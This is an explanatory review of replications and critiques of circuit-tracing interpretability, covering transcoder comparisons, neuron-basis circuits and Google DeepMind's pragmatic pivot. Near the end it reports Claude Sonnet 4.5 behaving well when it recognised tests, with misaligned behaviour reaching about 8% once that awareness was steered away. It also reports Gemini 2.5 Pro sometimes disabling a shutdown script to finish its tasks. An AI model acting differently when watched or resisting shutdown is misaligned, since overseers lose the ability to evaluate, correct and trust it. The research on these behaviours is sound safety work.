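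Circuit-tracer shares two authors with the original papers, so these separate implementations are important, though they aren't fully independent either. Lin (2025) writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations understand and implement the method. That help made errors less likely, but it also made other groups less likely to make different choices and get a different answer.

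### A task with a known mechanism

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in this model in 2023 that suppress years before the start year and promote later ones.

For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and wrote their own code to build the graphs. They picked the most influential features in the graph for 1711, then measured how much each one directly promotes every possible answer:

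c(f, t) = a_f · (Σ_ℓ d_f^ℓ)ᵀ u_t

Here a_f is the feature's activity, the d's are the vectors it writes at each layer, and u_t is the direction that raises the score of year t. They repeated this for about 100 start years, which gave a grid for each feature. If a feature compares two years, the boundary between suppressed and promoted answers should move as the start year changes.

Few of the features they describe behaved like this:

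| Start years for which the feature contributes | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, the opposite of what the task needs |
| Odd years | Even years |

The feature in the first row promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. It acts as a rough rule that large numbers are likely to be right. The features in the next two rows look more like special cases. The last one is also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general. But a feature for contrasting pairs could promote even numbers after odd ones without representing anything that general.

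The neurons in the 2023 study showed a clearer pattern, in which the years they promoted depended on the start year. The difference may be partly because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many. A feature that contributes only when the start year is 11 will look important in a graph for 1711. The sparsity penalty may also have split one general mechanism into several narrow features.

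The study didn't settle which description is closer to what GPT-2 does, because it measured direct contributions, not the effects of interventions. For some features, the grid also didn't match the example texts. The feature in the first row is most active just before the larger years in a passage, as if it were comparing years, but its grid shows little sign of a comparison. Goodfire suspects that the grid misses interactions between features.

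The result is still partly encouraging, because the method found relevant features from one prompt, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But a researcher who had only this graph might have concluded that GPT-2 relies mainly on special cases and rough rules, and would have missed the simpler pattern in the neurons.

### Ambiguous clauses and the letters in words

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a report on these efforts, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Lindsey, Ameisen and Batson, who had worked on the Claude papers, were among its 18 authors.

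One of its examples is a study by Hanna and Mueller of how Llama 3.2 1B reads the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, as in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". Hanna and Mueller found features that mark the end of a clause and others that mark a word as the subject of a sentence. When they intervened on these features, the model continued the fragment differently.

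This is better evidence than Goodfire's because it includes an intervention and because the effect concerns grammar, where the feature labels imply a fairly specific prediction. It also applies the method to a kind of question that none of the ten Claude studies addressed.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe features for the letters in a word, such as "begins with the letter A". These features often match the task poorly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for "-ent" itself. The researchers don't know whether the model combines several rough rules that are correct only in combination or has one good rule that the transcoder has split into pieces. The same uncertainty applies to Goodfire's greater-than features.

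### Comparing transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama

Four teams split the testing of eleven types of transcoder. The comparison between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders was the most relevant to the Claude papers, because Anthropic had measured the advantage of the cross-layer type mainly on a private 18-layer model.

To compare cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) fairly with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, the teams gave both roughly the same number of parameters. In a 12-layer model, a cross-layer feature has one detection pattern and an average of 6.5 output vectors, while a per-layer feature has one of each. A cross-layer feature therefore needs about 3.75 times as many parameters (7.5 / 2), so the teams gave the CLTs a quarter as many features.

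The CLTs still had better replacement scores at the sparsity levels that matter for reading graphs, and the same was true on Llama 3.2 1B. But Lindsey and colleagues stress that per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were not dramatically worse. PLTs are also much easier to train, since a researcher can train the layers separately. The first release of circuit-tracer used them. The comparison doesn't resolve the objection that CLTs can leave out intermediate steps, because the replacement score doesn't measure whether a graph shows the right steps.

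Two other experiments show how little one measure of quality reveals about another:

- Some transcoders had a skip connection, an extra linear path from the input of an MLP layer to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error of PLTs on GPT-2 but did not improve their replacement scores. On Llama it gave a small overall advantage, though CLTs remained better.
- The researchers further trained one GPT-2 transcoder so that the predictions of the whole replacement model would be closer to the original's. The difference between the predictions, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

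In the second experiment, the substitute became better at imitating the model's output, but its graphs became slightly less complete. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make a transcoder look better or worse than it would be in use.

### Sensible but less exciting

According to the joint report, the rebuilt versions reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense and included some unexpected mechanisms, but they also had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. In many cases, too many error nodes made it impossible to trace the important circuit. Lindsey and colleagues add that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were "often less 'exciting'" than those in Haiku.

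There are at least three possible reasons. Small models can do less, so there is less to find. The transcoders for open models were smaller than Claude's and may have missed more. The Claude papers presented a selection of successes, which is a demanding standard for other researchers' first attempts. The results on rhyme partly support the first explanation, since the clearest match to Claude's planning site was in a model with 27 billion parameters. Telling these explanations apart would require a large open model with a transcoder as good as Claude's.

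### Tracing with ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim that a language model's neurons are too hard to interpret, on which the case for training a transcoder rests. The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, built circuits directly from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has no dictionary to train, and therefore no error nodes for activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce.

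They argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly, for two reasons. The first concerns which numbers to count as neurons. An MLP layer calculates the activity of its neurons, h, and then mixes them to produce its output:

m = W_down h

The layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, before the mixing, so the entries of h are more likely than those of m to have a meaning of their own. Earlier work on circuits often compared dictionary features with the individual numbers in m. Switching to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

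The other problem was the method for ranking neurons. Many researchers use integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's importance by changing its activity in small steps and averaging the effect. This is slow and can be inaccurate. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass and, much like an attribution graph, holds attention weights, normalisation and other nonlinear parts fixed.

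They tested the circuits on agreement between subjects and verbs. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", not "likes". To test a circuit C, they set every neuron outside it to its average activity and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for the averaged one and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no more faithful at the same size.

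### The Dallas circuit without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that the Claude paper had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

Steering five of the six groups of neurons changed Llama's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, and that group also seems to have mattered least in Claude. On most of 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

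This is useful evidence for the Texas step because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. Training a transcoder might produce an intermediate concept that the model doesn't use, but it can't explain one that also appears in the ordinary neurons of another model.

The match between the groups is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew the six groups from the Claude paper before they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and they had excluded another 12 by hand. The labels are also less convincing than the steering results because some fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

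The study also doesn't show that neurons are as good as Anthropic's CLTs, because the benchmark compared them with sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the obvious comparison, in which the tracing algorithm stays the same and neurons replace the CLT. (Their baseline set weakly active neurons to zero first.)

Earlier evidence favoured transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that, in one layer of GPT-2 on the greater-than task, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. The advantage held only for circuits of fewer than 24 features, at which point adding one more feature made the transcoder's performance drop sharply.

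### Features that turn out to be neurons

These results may be compatible because many transcoder features are copies of neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in 13 open transcoders (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026). Piotrowski, who helped write circuit-tracer, was working at Anthropic by then.

They compared each feature's detection pattern and output vector with those of every neuron in the layer. If both closely matched the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, they called it a neuron feature. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders, they also made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

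The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of the million features in their largest dictionary, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity are counted separately. The other features may still describe something real, but retraining the dictionary would mostly produce different ones.

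Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between how the transcoder and the model respond to small changes in the input. Olah had trained for this agreement in his toy model to stop the transcoder from memorising an answer.

Transcoders did have advantages. For most common two-word phrases, they had a feature that was active on the phrase, while the model almost never had such a neuron. When Gemma 3 translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder's features combined two to four neurons and represented "red" more cleanly. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such combinations as units.

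In later work at Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude that represent position in a line of text. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight similar features followed the activity of a single neuron, which suggests a different reading of that finding.

Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders, and all the models were base models with up to 27 billion parameters. The authors examined only two CLTs, both small. In those, the features that wrote most across layers resembled neurons least. The authors take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation. Whether this is true of Claude's CLT is unknown, and only Anthropic could test it.

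The two studies suggest that researchers should try neurons first, particularly in late layers, and should have to show what a dictionary adds, but they don't show that transcoders are useless. Starting with neurons would help small groups that can't afford to train a CLT.

### "Thinking" in quotation marks

The first reactions came from the press. Fortune (2025) related the work to practical problems: people can't predict when a model will hallucinate, they don't know why some jailbreaks work better than others, and businesses hesitate to use a technology they don't understand. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* opened with the carrot couplet. It said without qualification that Claude planned ahead, but put quotation marks around "thinking" when describing Claude's search for a rhyme.

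Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, called the work "fascinating" in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. She said that models develop reasoning structures that "look a lot like associative memory", and that IBM had seen similar behaviour in its own models. Associative memory, which retrieves one thing when prompted with another, is a more modest description than planning and could explain how "grab it" activates "rabbit".

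Both descriptions can be right, because *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines planning only by what a planned word causes, not by how it became active.

"Thinking" is harder to defend because nobody has tested it in a comparable way. Anthropic put the word "thoughts" in the title of its summary for general readers, but the experiments only show which internal states affect the output. Reading more into the word, such as conscious deliberation, goes beyond the evidence, so TIME's use of quotation marks seems about right.

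### The defence of model biology

In the joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath defend the comparison with biology. They start, as the Claude papers do, from the fact that nobody designed a model's mechanisms. They add that biology has useful theories at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and that none of them has to explain everything. Researchers could likewise study a model's behaviour, internal representations and circuits to answer different questions.

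In this version of the comparison, circuits have no special status. The three authors say that experiments on behaviour alone uncovered many important phenomena, including unfaithful chains of thought. They compare this to genetics and the theory of evolution, which began with observations of whole organisms. Researchers need to look inside a model when its behaviour leaves a question open, such as whether it "truly" plans or only appears to.

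They place attribution graphs at the exploratory stage and compare them to the careful cataloguing of finches' beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution. They also think the field has spent long enough building tools. The existing ones are imperfect but good enough to answer many questions, and using them should show which improvements matter.

The argument is a reasonable defence of studying models case by case. It is a weaker defence of this instrument, because careful observation is only as useful as the instrument is accurate. Unlike a naturalist remeasuring a beak, a researcher who retrains a transcoder may find different features.

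In the same report, Nanda and Lindsey suggest timing how long researchers take to get from a puzzling behaviour to a correct, validated explanation, with and without a given tool. The Claude papers justify attribution graphs largely by the time they save in finding hypotheses, and this measurement would test that claim directly.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most optimistic about the field's prospects. He compares its goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI model. He writes that several recent breakthroughs convinced him that researchers are "on the right track" and might succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

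By contrast, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* on 1 December 2025, Nanda explained that his team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on concrete tasks.

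The team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by making their reconstructions more accurate at a given sparsity. Looking back, the researchers couldn't say how useful a lower error was. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

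Their main example of a better approach comes from a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey, who was first author on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

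A second example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematical problems. The DeepMind researchers read its chain of thought and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified the priority in the prompt, the model always complied.

These examples count against using an elaborate method first, but they don't show that attribution graphs fail, since nobody used them in either case. The DeepMind team credits sparse autoencoders with some unexpected discoveries, including features for known and unknown entities, a hidden goal and implicit planning. It considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset to study it. The team also recommends that anyone who has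 trained CLTs and can easily make attribution graphs treat the graphs as "a standard tool".

In practice, this is close to the position of the joint report, which Nanda had helped write four months earlier. The disagreement is mainly about how much effort the field should put into exploration. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds concrete tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful while he is still working out what is going on.

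### Replies to the pivot

One reader objected that curiosity often drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind researchers agree that some of the field should work this way, but they expect too many people to choose this kind of work because researchers enjoy it most. They suggest setting a time limit for exploration and then looking for a task on which the findings help.

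A reader who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* thought instead that the pivot should have come sooner. The reader called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the field for letting one approach dominate for years.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods, which need a lot of resources, with methods that need few and ignore the model's internals. The research that survives is then whatever did well in that comparison, which may not be the research that produced the most understanding.

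This is a risk if every task rewards only a change in behaviour, but a task can also measure understanding. The DeepMind team's example is an audit in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it. The biology paper's study of a hidden goal was not blinded in this way.

### The method in 2026

Researchers kept using the method after the pivot, mostly on open models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applied circuit tracing to the memory of AI agents, using transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen had released for Qwen-3. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that circuit-tracer could now load a type of transcoder trained by researchers at Meta.

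They also describe a tool by Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. It searches attribution graphs for motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in a network. Systems biologists use the same analysis on living cells. The biology paper had compared the Dallas circuit to one motif, the coherent feedforward loop, on the basis of a single graph. With Kenney's tool, researchers could count how often that motif appears across many graphs and check whether it appears more often than expected by chance.

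There is less evidence that the method has become part of routine safety work. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that nobody had yet systematically studied the circuits behind refusal, jailbreaks or unfaithful chains of thought, although the Claude papers had examined examples of each. The 2026 studies of neurons and transcoders mainly tested and improved the method. The interpretability result that mattered in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a steering vector. An equally clear example for attribution graphs would be a graph that revealed a problem simpler methods had missed, before the model was released.
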